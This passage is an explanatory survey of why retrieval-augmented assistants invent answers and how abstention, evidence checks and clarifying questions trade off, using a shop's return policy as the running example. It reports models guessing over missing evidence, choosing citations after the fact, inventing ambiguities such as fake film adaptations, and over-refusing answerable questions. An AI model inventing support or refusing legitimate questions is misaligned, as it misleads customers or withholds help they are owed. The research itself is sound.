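The pretraining argument explains why the model lacks the mattress rule and where a plausible number comes from, but it doesn't directly explain why the model fails to detect that the rule is missing from the help pages. The rule is arbitrary, so no amount of skill would reveal it, but anyone who reads the retrieved passages can see that they don't mention mattresses.

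Kalai and colleagues' theory allows for this second kind of error. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, counts letters reliably. The information was in the question, so V3's problem was a poor method rather than a missing fact. Overlooking that a passage contains nothing about mattresses seems closer to this than to the birthday example. The formula does not predict how often that will happen.

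An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines hallucination relative to the training text. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates under that definition only if it can produce statements that are absent from Wikipedia. A return period that the model correctly reproduces from another shop's website in its training text would therefore not count as a hallucination, although it would be an ungrounded answer for this shop. The 2025 version includes prompts, so it can treat the help pages and the question as one long prompt. But it assumes that the training conversations resemble the prompts users will later write, which Kalai and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They also leave out errors that depend on what the user meant by an ambiguous question.

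The scoring argument better explains the example of the help page that lacks the answer, because it applies even when the model has noticed the gap. But scoring can't be the whole explanation, since models don't guess every time a fact is missing. In RefusalBench, a missing fact was the easiest of the six flaws for models to recognise, and in DeclineCraft, retrieval more than tripled correct abstention. The results of Yeh and Li suggest why the rate of guessing varies so much. Scoring may incline a model to answer, but a passage that closely resembles the question makes an answer much more likely.

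In Foo and colleagues' policy test, GPT-4o answered 39% of the uncovered questions despite the strict prompt to say "I don't know". It may have mistaken a related passage for an answer, or the prompt may not have overcome a learned habit of guessing. A test could separate these explanations by first asking the model whether the passages contain the answer, then checking how often it answers after saying no.

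### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no language model can be entirely free of hallucination. The paper defines hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the correct output, where a computer could run both the model and the rule that gives correct outputs. It then uses results from learning theory to show that no model can learn every such rule.

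Suppose we list all possible models and all possible questions. We can then use a *diagonal argument* to define a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one answer wrong.

The conclusion is a poor guide to how often a model fails, because a model could be wrong about infinitely many questions that almost nobody asks. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that some errors are unavoidable but argue that their probability can be made very small. They therefore think the formal result cannot explain the problems people have with language models in practice.

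Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a system need not answer every question. They describe a program that uses a calculator and a database of fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never invents an answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same argument, saying that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

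The two sides disagree partly because they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists, because it differs from that answer. But for the shop's customer, being told that the rule is missing is very different from being given a false rule. If hallucination means inventing a fact, the example from Kalai and colleagues disproves the claim that every system must hallucinate.

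But their program avoids mistakes by accepting only questions it can match exactly. A shop's assistant has to interpret whatever customers type and determine whether a help page covers it. If the pages mentioned "bedding", the assistant could be wrong about whether that includes mattresses. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. An assistant can therefore avoid inventing rules by abstaining whenever there is doubt, but it will then withhold some answers that its help pages contain.

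## What reduces invented answers, and what does it cost?

A shop that wants its assistant to invent fewer rules can rewrite the instructions, check the retrieved passages before the model answers, choose a model trained to abstain, or check the answer before the customer sees it. Each method also blocks some correct answers.

### Telling the model that it may decline

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply because they need no new software. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, recommends explicitly allowing the model to say "I don't know" and telling it to use only the supplied documents. For documents longer than about 20,000 tokens, the guide recommends having the model copy out relevant quotes word for word before it answers, and say so if it finds none. Quoting first might help with the mattress question, because a model that has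 to find a sentence about returning mattresses is less likely to present the coat rule as the rule for mattresses.

Anthropic writes that giving a model permission to admit uncertainty can "drastically reduce false information", but gives no measurements. In Foo and colleagues' policy test, a strict prompt of this kind cut the share of answers that were mostly wrong from 42% to 26%.

Some prompts make models more likely to invent answers. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain prompt with SuRe, a more elaborate method that assumes the passages contain the answer. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek's chat model declined 76% of the questions whose evidence was missing, compared with 1% with SuRe. SuRe also raised the share of answerable questions answered correctly from 69% to 84%, so a developer who tested only answerable questions would have chosen it.

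### When a passage is missing, and when it is wrong

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) on the same questions with three kinds of passage sets. The first kind supported the right answer, and the second lacked it. For the third, Setiawan replaced the answer in a genuine passage with a wrong one and put that passage among four others that did not contain the answer. For a question about who sang a certain song, the edited passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn.

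The table shows how often the models answered, averaged over the three models and two sets of questions. Answering was the right response only in the last column.

| Method | Answer missing | Misleading passage | Supporting passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | 6% | 58% | 92% |
| The same, with an instruction to abstain if information is missing | under 1% | 42% | 79% |
| The same, reasoning about the passages first | 0% | 38% | 79% |
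| Abstain if the model's answer from memory differs | under 1% | 13% | 33% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | under 1% | 14% | 55% |

The instruction to abstain nearly eliminated answers when the information was missing, but the models still answered 42% of the questions that came with a misleading passage. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. The instruction also removed 378 answers to questions that came with good passages, and 46% of those answers had been correct.

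For the last two methods, the model also answered each question without any passages, and the system compared the results. This caught many more misleading passages but discarded a large share of the good answers. Setiawan presents both methods as diagnostic tests rather than remedies. They would work poorly for a shop, because the model has learned other shops' return periods, which could override the correct one.

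Counting every answer to a misleading passage as a failure is rather harsh, since the prompt told the models to answer from the passages. A model that repeats "Anne Archer" gives a false answer, but not an invented one, because a source supports it. If the shop's help page still shows last year's return period, the shop has to correct the page, because telling the assistant to stick to it can't help.

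The excellent results on questions with missing answers also call for caution. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters, instructing them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the questions whose answers were missing, and refused up to 30% of the questions that the documents did answer.

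The gaps in Chen and colleagues' test were probably harder to notice than those in Setiawan's. Setiawan removed every supporting passage, whereas many of Chen and colleagues' questions lacked only one fact and kept most of the evidence. Setiawan's models also had to choose "answer" or "abstain" in a fixed form, which made declining an obvious option. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a similar effect of the passages in law. The correct refusal rate was 95% with random passages, but passages on the right topic were much easier to mistake for evidence. The shop's coat and laptop rules are on the right topic, so its results would probably be closer to Chen and colleagues' than to Setiawan's.

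### The cost of using only the documents

The instruction to use only the documents can also keep a model from giving facts it could otherwise give. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, with 147 runs for each arrangement.

| What the model received | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages, with an instruction to use only them | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant passages, with the same instruction | 0% | 100% |
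| No passages, with an instruction to answer from its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |

The model followed the instruction every time when the passages were irrelevant. It was about six points less accurate with the passages the search found than with no passages. For example, it correctly answered from memory that Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but replied "Not enough information" when the search returned passages without the answer.

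The six-point difference is weak evidence that retrieval hurts. The 147 runs used only 37 different questions, mostly about famous people and places, and the instructions differed as well as the passages. The result would be very different for a shop, because the model has no reliable memory of the shop's private rules. Using only the documents makes their quality more important. Fasolino also altered facts in the retrieved passages. Of the questions the model had answered correctly with the original passages, it failed 36% when one passage was altered and 72% when all three were. Some of these failures were abstentions rather than false answers.

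### Checking the passages and the model's confidence

A separate program can decide whether the system should answer, rather than relying on the model to notice a gap. Joren and colleagues base this decision on the model's own confidence and a label for whether the context is sufficient. They consider it too strict to abstain whenever the context is insufficient, because models still answer some of those questions correctly.

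1. A separate model labels the retrieved text sufficient or insufficient.
2. The answering model estimates how likely its answer is to be correct. Some models state a probability directly. For others, the system samples 20 answers and repeatedly asks the model whether they are correct.
3. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, combines the label and the confidence into one score that predicts whether the answer is wrong.
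4. The system abstains if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold, which the operator can change.

The result depends on *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers, and *selective accuracy*, the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose the shop's assistant drafts answers to ten questions, and the system ranks the drafts from most to least reliable. The fifth, eighth and tenth drafts are wrong. The table shows what happens when the shop lets through more or fewer drafts, including the average score at two values of *k*, the penalty for a wrong answer.

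| Answers let through | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100% | 70% | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Top seven | 70% | 86% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Top four | 40% | 100% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At *k* = 1 the shop should let through seven answers, and at *k* = 4 only four, even though this withholds three correct ones. Changing the threshold only moves the shop between rows, whereas a better ranking improves the rows themselves. If the sufficiency label moved the wrong answer from fifth to seventh place, the shop could let through six answers, all correct.

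Joren and colleagues found that adding the label raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using confidence alone. The largest gains were for Gemma on HotpotQA. The label made no difference for Gemma on the harder MuSiQue questions. Gemma was only 18.4% accurate on these, so confidence alone may already have been enough to identify most of the errors.

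This method suits a general assistant better than one for a shop. It counts a correct answer as a success even when the documents don't support it, and it relies partly on confidence, which can be misleading when the facts are private. Chen and colleagues showed this with NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model could have learned in training. Four methods that estimated confidence or support from a generated answer ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones only 50% to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

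### Checking the passages alone

Chen and colleagues built a checker, RINSE, that reads only the question and the passages. It adds three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains a possible answer, and whether a small language model's internal state suggests that the passages are sufficient when read together. The last score helps when the answer depends on several passages. On the invented news, RINSE ranked the sufficient passages higher 77% of the time.

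Across six datasets, RINSE did so 83.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the best earlier method and 78.4% for GPT-6 Luna when asked directly. It took 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, less time than any of the 12 models needed to write a short answer. It did worst on SQuAD 2.0, at 68.4%, while GPT-6 Luna reached 79.9%. That is a concern for the shop because SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions have the same structure as the mattress question.

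Good ranking doesn't guarantee a large improvement for users. When RINSE decided whether the 12 models could answer, they answered 51.1% of insufficient cases, down from 63.6%. They also answered fewer of the sufficient cases, 78.3% instead of 86.1%.

We can estimate when this is worthwhile. Suppose that all the blocked answers to uncovered questions were false, and that all the other blocked answers were correct. If *u* is again the share of uncovered questions, the check improves the average score when

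12.5 × u × k > 7.8 × (1 − u)

If one in ten customers asks an uncovered question, the check is worthwhile only if the penalty *k* is above 5.6. At *k* = 4, the shop would lose slightly more from blocked correct answers than it gained from blocked false ones. For the check to be worthwhile at *k* = 4, more than about 13% of questions would have to be uncovered. A different threshold or a stronger answering model would change these numbers, so the shop would have to measure for itself how many correct and false answers the check blocks.

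### Why adding "I don't know" to the training data can fail

Developers can also train the answering model itself to abstain. Joren and colleagues tried a simple version of this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained one copy of each on 2,000 questions with the correct answers. For other copies, they changed 400 of the answers to "I don't know", choosing the questions either at random or from those with insufficient context. The table gives the results on MuSiQue.

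| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None, ordinary RAG | 19.6% | 53.6% | 26.8% |
| | All correct answers | 29.2% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| | "I don't know" for 400 insufficient cases | 25.0% | 38.8% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B | None, ordinary RAG | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| | All correct answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| | "I don't know" for 400 insufficient cases | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

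When trained with the "I don't know" examples, both models abstained more often than when trained on answers alone, but less often than before any training. The pattern was the same on HotpotQA. Choosing the 400 examples from those with insufficient context worked about as well as choosing them at random.

The small share of such examples may explain the failure. In the MuSiQue test questions, 55.4% had insufficient context. If the training questions were similar, changing 20% of the answers left about 35% that still taught the model to answer without enough evidence. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) similarly argues that training only on answers never teaches a model what to do when the evidence is missing. Its method trains the model on matched versions of each question, with supporting, conflicting or no evidence. The model learned to abstain when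 the search had missed the answer, with no significant loss of accuracy on supported questions. The paper leaves open whether this works for partly relevant passages, which is the harder case for a shop.

### Rewarding the right judgement about the evidence

GRACE gives the model a separate reward for judging whether the passages are sufficient. About half of the training examples include the supporting passage. In the rest, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues replaced it with another passage that the search might plausibly return. The model has to either mark the evidence as sufficient and quote it, or mark it as insufficient.

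| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not follow the required format | 0 |
| Misjudges whether the evidence is sufficient | 0.5 |
| Correctly marks the evidence as insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly marks the evidence as sufficient | 1.5, plus credit for the right quote and answer |

A model that guesses correctly from insufficient evidence but presents the answer as supported scores only 0.5, so it no longer benefits from guessing. The next table compares the trained models with the original models, which were given a prompt with examples. QASPER consists of questions about research papers.

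| Model and dataset | Correct, answerable: before | After | Declined, unanswerable: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.8% | 74.3% | 42.2% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% | 91.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.6% | 70.1% | 30.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 44.6% |

The QASPER results are impressive because both models declined far more of the unanswerable questions with little downside. For Llama on HotpotQA, the training instead produced 182 more correct answers but 91 fewer correct refusals. If the original model had declined the questions it failed to answer, this change would be an improvement only for *k* below 2.

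GRACE also counts a reply as declining to answer if it contains a warning that the evidence is insufficient, followed by a best guess. That is reasonable for a research assistant, but a shop's customer who reads "This isn't on our pages, but it is probably 30 days" may remember only the 30 days.

The same comparison included models with less balanced training. The 8-billion-parameter version of ARENA, whose reward did not account for missing evidence, declined 0.4% of the unanswerable QASPER questions. A Trust-Align model of the same size declined 97.6% of them, but answered only 9.7% of the answerable ones correctly. In DeclineCraft, Thakur and colleagues also found that fine-tuning for abstention improved models on one kind of question at the expense of the other.

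### Teaching different responses for different gaps

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of responses, one for the model to prefer and one for it to avoid. Which response is preferred depends on whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it. The model's knowledge is tested by asking it the question several times without passages, and GPT-4o judges whether the passages contain the answer.

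| | Passages contain the answer | Passages lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Prefer the correct answer to "I don't know" | Prefer the correct answer to "I don't know" or an error taken from the passages |
| Model does not know | Prefer the correct answer to "I don't know" or an invented one | Prefer "I don't know" to any answer, including the correct one |

Penalising even the correct answer in the last case makes sense, because the model could only have reached it by luck. Rewarding it would encourage more guesses, most of them false.

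ERA also gives some pairs more weight. Added parts of the model estimate whether the passages support an answer, once from the question alone and once after reading the passages. Each estimate divides a total of 1 between "supported" (*s*), "unsupported" (*n*) and "uncertain" (*v*). The conflict between them is

κ = s₁n₂ + n₁s₂

and the weight of the pair is

w = 1 + γκ(1 − v₂)

where γ controls the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the first estimate is 0.7 supported and 0.1 unsupported, and the second is 0.1 supported and 0.8 unsupported. The conflict is then 0.57. With γ = 1, the pair counts about one and a half times as much as usual. If the passages leave the model very uncertain, the weight stays close to 1.

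The main results combine the quality of answers and abstentions into one F1 score. ERA scored 0.545 with Qwen3-8B and 0.604 with Llama, while the best earlier method, DTA, scored 0.465 and 0.524. With Llama, ERA correctly abstained on 76% of the unanswerable questions, compared with DTA's 60%. With Qwen, it abstained on only 41%, compared with DTA's 48%, but scored higher overall because it answered more questions correctly.

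The answers are still not accurate enough for a shop. In Shin and colleagues' results, the ERA-trained Llama was correct on 68% of the questions it attempted, and the ERA-trained Qwen on 53%. Answering at 68% accuracy beats abstaining only if *k* is at most about 2. ERA also teaches a model to answer from memory when the passages don't contain the answer, which suits a general assistant but not one that speaks for a shop. GRACE suits a shop better because its model says explicitly when the evidence is insufficient.

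### Checking the answer afterwards

A system can also check each claim against the documents after the model writes it. Anthropic suggests having the model look for a quote to support each claim and remove any claim without one. This should catch an invented mattress rule, as long as the model doesn't accept the coat rule as support.

Merely requiring a citation achieves much less. Do Rosario and colleagues examined the wrong answers that the commercial products in their study gave to questions the documents did answer. CustomGPT.ai's product cited sources in 98% of its wrong answers, and all of the wrong answers from Google's product came with retrieved passages. Customers therefore can't treat a citation as proof that somebody has checked the answer.

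A model can also choose the citation after it has settled on the answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested this by copying four words from a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of another Batman story, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

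The citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and in 2.9% on a dataset of web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the higher rates as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. But they measured how often planted words could attract a citation, which may differ from how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. Three search agents that developers had trained from the same model did no better. Their training rewarded correct answers, whether or not they cited the passage they used.

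A separate program can check whether the cited passage supports the claim. *HalluGuard*, a small checking model from 2025, caught 77.7% of the unsupported claims in a RAG test and accepted 90.7% of the supported ones. Because supported claims were far more common, more than half of its warnings were false alarms (about 1,400, compared with 984 correct warnings).

Different checkers can also give very different results. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them on the same AI-written answers about scientific papers. The share of citations they judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. On 208 scientific claims that people had labelled, most checkers were either lenient or strict.

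| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

A shop that used AttrScore would let nearly half of the unsupported claims through. With DeBERTa it would catch almost all of them but block three quarters of the supported ones. Much of the difference comes from the cutoff each checker uses. When Goo and colleagues adjusted the cutoffs, they found that AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa separated the two kinds of claim about equally well.

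The operator can choose the cutoff from labelled examples. Suppose people have labelled 99 claims as unsupported, and the operator wants to catch at least 90% of such claims. The checker scores each claim, with low scores for weak support. The operator sorts the 99 scores and uses the 90th lowest as the cutoff, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. The checker flags every new claim at or below that score. If future claims resemble the labelled ones, it will catch a new unsupported claim with a probability of at least 90%.

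The method does not limit how many supported claims the checker wrongly flags. With a poor checker, the shop might have to withhold most answers or send them to staff. No support check will catch an answer copied accurately from an outdated page, because the page supports it.

### Who should decide how often the assistant declines?

The vendor often decides by default whether a product answers or declines when its search results are weak. According to do Rosario and colleagues, the invented answers in the products they tested came mainly from how each product handles such results. A shop that bought Google's product, which almost never declined, would get a system that nearly always answers, whether or not that suited the shop's customers.

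The shop can decide better, because it knows what a mistake costs and can find out how often customers ask questions that its pages don't cover. But an invented return period may cost a customer the refund while costing the shop nothing, unless the customer complains or sues. The Air Canada ruling shifted that cost to the company. The shop should therefore include the customer's loss in *k* as well as its own.

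Models don't reliably act on a penalty stated in the prompt. An operator therefore can't depend on the approach used in the evaluations that *Answer or Abstain* (2026) describes, where the prompt states the penalty and the model works out when to abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several experiments, including one in which abstention barely changed as the stated penalty rose. Adding an explicit "I don't know" option often had more effect than changing the penalty.

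The evidence is mixed, however. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model abstained more when its instructions set a higher confidence threshold. But it gave its own confidence about one and a half times as much weight as the threshold, so an operator who asked for an 80% threshold would not have got exactly 80%.

A separate check with an adjustable cutoff gives the operator more direct control, and the cutoff can vary by subject. A wrong answer about gift wrapping does little harm, so the shop can set a fairly loose cutoff for that subject. For returns, it can set a stricter cutoff and send the unanswered questions to staff, if it has enough people to answer them.

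## Should the assistant ask, search again or say it does not know?

An assistant can be unsure because the user's meaning is unclear or because it lacks the fact. The two causes are easy to confuse because in both cases the model tends to give different answers when it is given the same question several times.

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, show how the two kinds of uncertainty combine:

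p(a | q) = Σ p(d | q) · p(a | d)

Here *q* is the question, *d* is one precise reading of it, and *a* is an answer. The probability of an answer can be low because the question has many readings or because the model doesn't know the answer to any of them, and we can't tell which from the total probability alone.

### Fixing the reading

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate the two by fixing the reading and checking whether the answers still disagree. One model writes several clarified versions of the question, and another answers each version ten times. If the answers change from version to version, the question is probably ambiguous. If they disagree within a single version, the model probably lacks the fact. In terms of entropy, which measures disagreement,

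H(Y) = I(Y; C) + Σ p(c) · H(Y | c)

where *Y* is the answer and *C* the clarified version. I(Y; C) is the disagreement that comes from the choice of reading, and the last term is the average disagreement that remains once the reading is fixed.

The table applies this to the imaginary shop, with two equally likely products in each row. The model has learned the rules for coats and laptops. For any other product, its answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no".

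| Request | Total disagreement | From the meaning | From the missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I return this after 30 days?" (coat or laptop) | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| "Can I swap this?" (coat or laptop) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| "Can I return this after 30 days?" (coat or mattress) | 0.81 bits | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Answers to the return and exchange questions about a coat or laptop both split evenly between "yes" and "no", so counting answers can't tell the two questions apart. Specifying which item the user means shows that a clarifying question would resolve the return question but not the exchange question.

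Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA. The part of the disagreement that came from different readings of a question identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.72, where guessing scores 0.5. Total disagreement scored only 0.55. Replacing the model's clarified questions with precise ones written by people raised the score to 0.90, so the method was limited mainly by the model's ability to think of the possible readings.

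The experiments did not separately test whether the remaining disagreement identifies missing facts. Disagreement would certainly miss some, because a model that invents the same mattress rule every time gives consistent answers. The experiments also used no retrieved documents. For a shop, checking whether the help pages answer each reading of the question would be more reliable than checking whether the model's answers agree.

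### Knowing that an answer is doubtful, but not why

Cole and colleagues had Google's PaLM model write out one reading of each question and then answer it. They repeated this ten times and used the share of answers that matched the model's most likely answer as its confidence. On AmbigQA, PaLM could answer 26% of the questions while staying 80% accurate, compared with 17% when confidence was the probability the model assigned to its answer. For a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, the figures were 53% and 27%, respectively.

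At *k* = 4, answering with 80% accuracy is no better than abstaining. The test was also lenient, because it accepted an answer to any reading of the question, not just the one the user meant. Repetition helped decide whether to answer, but the researchers largely failed to predict which questions were ambiguous. Their best method was right 58% of the time, while calling every question ambiguous would have been right 53% of the time.

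Newer work has much the same difficulty. Baan and colleagues had models write ten answers to a question, read all ten, and then choose whether to answer, ask or abstain. For each group of questions, the table shows how often each model would have been right if it had answered them all, and how many were ambiguous. The figures are averages over three versions of the prompt.

| Model | Choice | Would have been right | Ambiguous questions |
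|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answer | 67% | 54% |
| | Ask | 34% | 64% |
| | Abstain | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer | 69% | 54% |
| | Ask | 17% | 61% |
| | Abstain | 12% | 54% |

The models were good at identifying questions they would get wrong, but much worse at deciding whether to ask or abstain. Most of the gain for Qwen came from abstaining. These models often still lacked the fact after asking a clarifying question, so Baan and colleagues let them sample ten new answers and then abstain.

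Models that can admit they don't have an answer do not necessarily ask for clarification when a question is unclear. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on unanswerable and underspecified questions in conversations where they had documents to read. The instructions gave the models a sentence to use when declining to answer and told them to request more information if a question was underspecified. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 often admitted that an answer was missing, which earlier models had rarely done. But models consistently did poorly on the underspecified questions, usually answering one plausible reading.

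### Checking for ambiguity before and after the search

Some ambiguity becomes apparent only in the documents a search returns. A user might ask whether "the language that descended from Common Brittonic" is still spoken, thinking there is only one, but the search returns passages on Welsh, Breton and Cornish. This example comes from *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026), which describes one small model trained to check for ambiguity twice, before the search using only the conversation and afterwards using the retrieved passages as well.

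The training data included questions that only look ambiguous. For example, "When are the services of this division available?" is clear if the user has already mentioned working in the Northeast division. The table shows how often each model correctly decided whether to ask.

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Ordinary clear questions | Clear questions that look ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Granite 4.1 (3 billion parameters) | 91% | 99.5% | 96% |
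| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93% | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48% | 91% | 92% |

GPT-5.6 Sol found slightly more of the ambiguous questions than the trained model, but it would also have asked about more than a quarter of the ordinary clear ones. GPT-4o found 60% of the ambiguous questions without passages and 33% of those with passages. The two sets of questions differ, so the passages may not explain the whole drop.

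The trained model made no mistakes on the 196 test questions that came with passages. However, the researchers wrote the ambiguous questions specially and took the clear ones from existing conversations, so the model may have learned to recognise differences between the two groups other than ambiguity. A related Granite model trained the same way still did better than the prompted models on banking and telecommunications questions, which were absent from the training data.

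### When asking only wastes the user's time

Suppose the assistant would be right only 30% of the time even after the user had clarified the request. With *k* = 4, answering would then score

0.3 − 4 × 0.7 = −2.5

The assistant should abstain immediately, which scores 0. If it asks a question first and then abstains, it scores −*c*, because the question only takes up the user's time.

The assistant may also know the answer to some readings and not others. If reading *i* has probability pᵢ and the assistant would answer it correctly with probability qᵢ, asking scores

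Σ pᵢ · max(0, qᵢ − k(1 − qᵢ)) − c

The zero is the score for abstaining, which the assistant does whenever an answer would score worse. Suppose 50% of the customers who ask about returning "this" mean a coat, 30% a laptop and 20% a mattress, and the help pages cover only coats and laptops. Asking scores 0.8 − *c*, because the assistant can help 80% of the customers and abstain for the rest. The assistant therefore shouldn't rule out asking just because the pages don't cover one reading. If the pages cover none of the readings, as with the exchange question, asking scores −*c*.

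Asking the user can still help, because the reply may supply the missing fact or lead the search to the right document. A customer might have an order confirmation that gives the return period. Or the shop's return rule for mattresses might be on a page that uses only the model name "Cloud 200". A search for "mattress" could miss that page, but if the customer names the model, a search for that name would probably find it.

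If the right page would make the assistant 95% sure, answering would score 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75. With a penalty of 0.2 for asking, a question is worthwhile if the chance that the reply leads to such a page is above 0.2 / 0.75, or about 27%. The assistant should therefore ask only for details that could change the search results, such as a model name.

### Questions that help the search

When a request is very vague, the search results may not include the right interpretation. Amazon has built a system for this exception. *ASK* (Sahay, Tekumalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who writes "earphones have issue connecting". The top search results all concern wireless earphones, so a question based on them would be about wireless problems, but this customer's earphones are wired.

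ASK therefore prepares some of its questions in advance.

1. A program groups past customer requests by type, such as pairing problems or battery problems.
2. For each group, a language model reads the documents that resolved those requests and lists the details that mattered, with their possible values. For pairing problems, one such detail is whether the earphones are wired or Bluetooth.
3. When a new request arrives, a classifier reads it along with the top search results. It decides whether to show a result, ask a question based on those results, or ask about one of the prepared details.
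4. A language model writes the question and offers the customer a choice of answers.

The researchers derived rough labels for training the classifier from the number of relevant details in each past request and how high the search had ranked the right document, so nobody had to label requests as vague or clear. A request counted as very vague if it had few details and the right document ranked low.

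On a public set of product searches, ASK placed the right product among the top five results 40.2% of the time after one question, compared with 38.7% for the best earlier method. In conversations of up to four turns, ASK raised this rate by 17 points and the earlier method by 10, though ASK's conversations were slightly longer. Choosing between the two sources of questions added little here, since using only the prepared details scored 40.1%, but it mattered more on Amazon's own troubleshooting data.

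In a four-week trial with real customers across six product categories, ASK increased the use of self-service troubleshooting by 35% and reduced contacts with human staff by 12.7%. This is valuable evidence that clarifying questions can help in practice, because most research on them relies on simulated users.

But every test request had a right document in the collection, and ASK's classifier cannot abstain. The study doesn't show what would happen with a request like the mattress question, which has no right document. The system might keep asking for details that wouldn't help it find an answer.

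### Clarifying questions that mislead

A clarifying question can also contain errors. If the shop's assistant asks "Is it clothing, electronics or a mattress?", the customer will reasonably assume it has a rule for all three, even if it doesn't.

In *Corpus-informed Retrieval Augmented Generation of Clarifying Questions*, Krasakis, Yates and Kanoulas (2024) studied questions that offer options the documents don't support. They used a dataset based on Bing searches, in which a question such as "Who are you shopping for?" comes with options such as men, women and kids. Only 52% of the words in the reference options appeared in the search snippets supplied with the dataset. Some of the missing words may have had synonyms in the snippets, but a model trained on such data can easily learn to offer options without checking the documents.

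To test this, the researchers removed the documents that supported one option and checked whether the model still offered it. A model trained on the Bing snippets produced the exact option 7.8% of the time with the documents and 3.5% without them. For a model whose training documents supported the options, the rate fell from 14.7% to 3.0%, so its questions depended more on the documents. These were small, older models, and the better-matched training did not improve results when the options were not known before the search.

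Models can also leave out options that the documents support. In the test by He and colleagues, 96% of the options GPT-5.6 Sol offered after retrieval were correct, but it offered only 64% of the options it should have. The trained Granite model offered 91% of them. A customer whose product is missing from the list may pick the closest one and get the wrong rule, so the list should include "something else".

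Some models ask about ambiguities they have invented. When their ten sampled answers named different actors for the same role, some of the models tested by Baan and colleagues explained the difference by making up film adaptations, then asked which film the user meant. The user can't give a useful answer and may come away believing that the made-up films are real.

An assistant can also accept a user's false premise by asking a clarifying question. If someone asks how many eggs tigers lay, "Do you mean Bengal or Siberian tigers?" sounds careful but implies that tigers lay eggs. If a customer mentions the shop's "premium return period" and the help pages don't describe one, the assistant should say that it can't find one, rather than ask which premium plan the customer has. It shouldn't claim that no such period exists.

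### When to stop searching

The question about tigers' eggs comes from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (January 2026), which examined when further searching stops helping. Half of its 1,188 test questions are unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, the premise is false or a detail is missing. Nine models answered without searching and then with up to ten searches per question.

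| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: correct | 55.5% | 68.8% |
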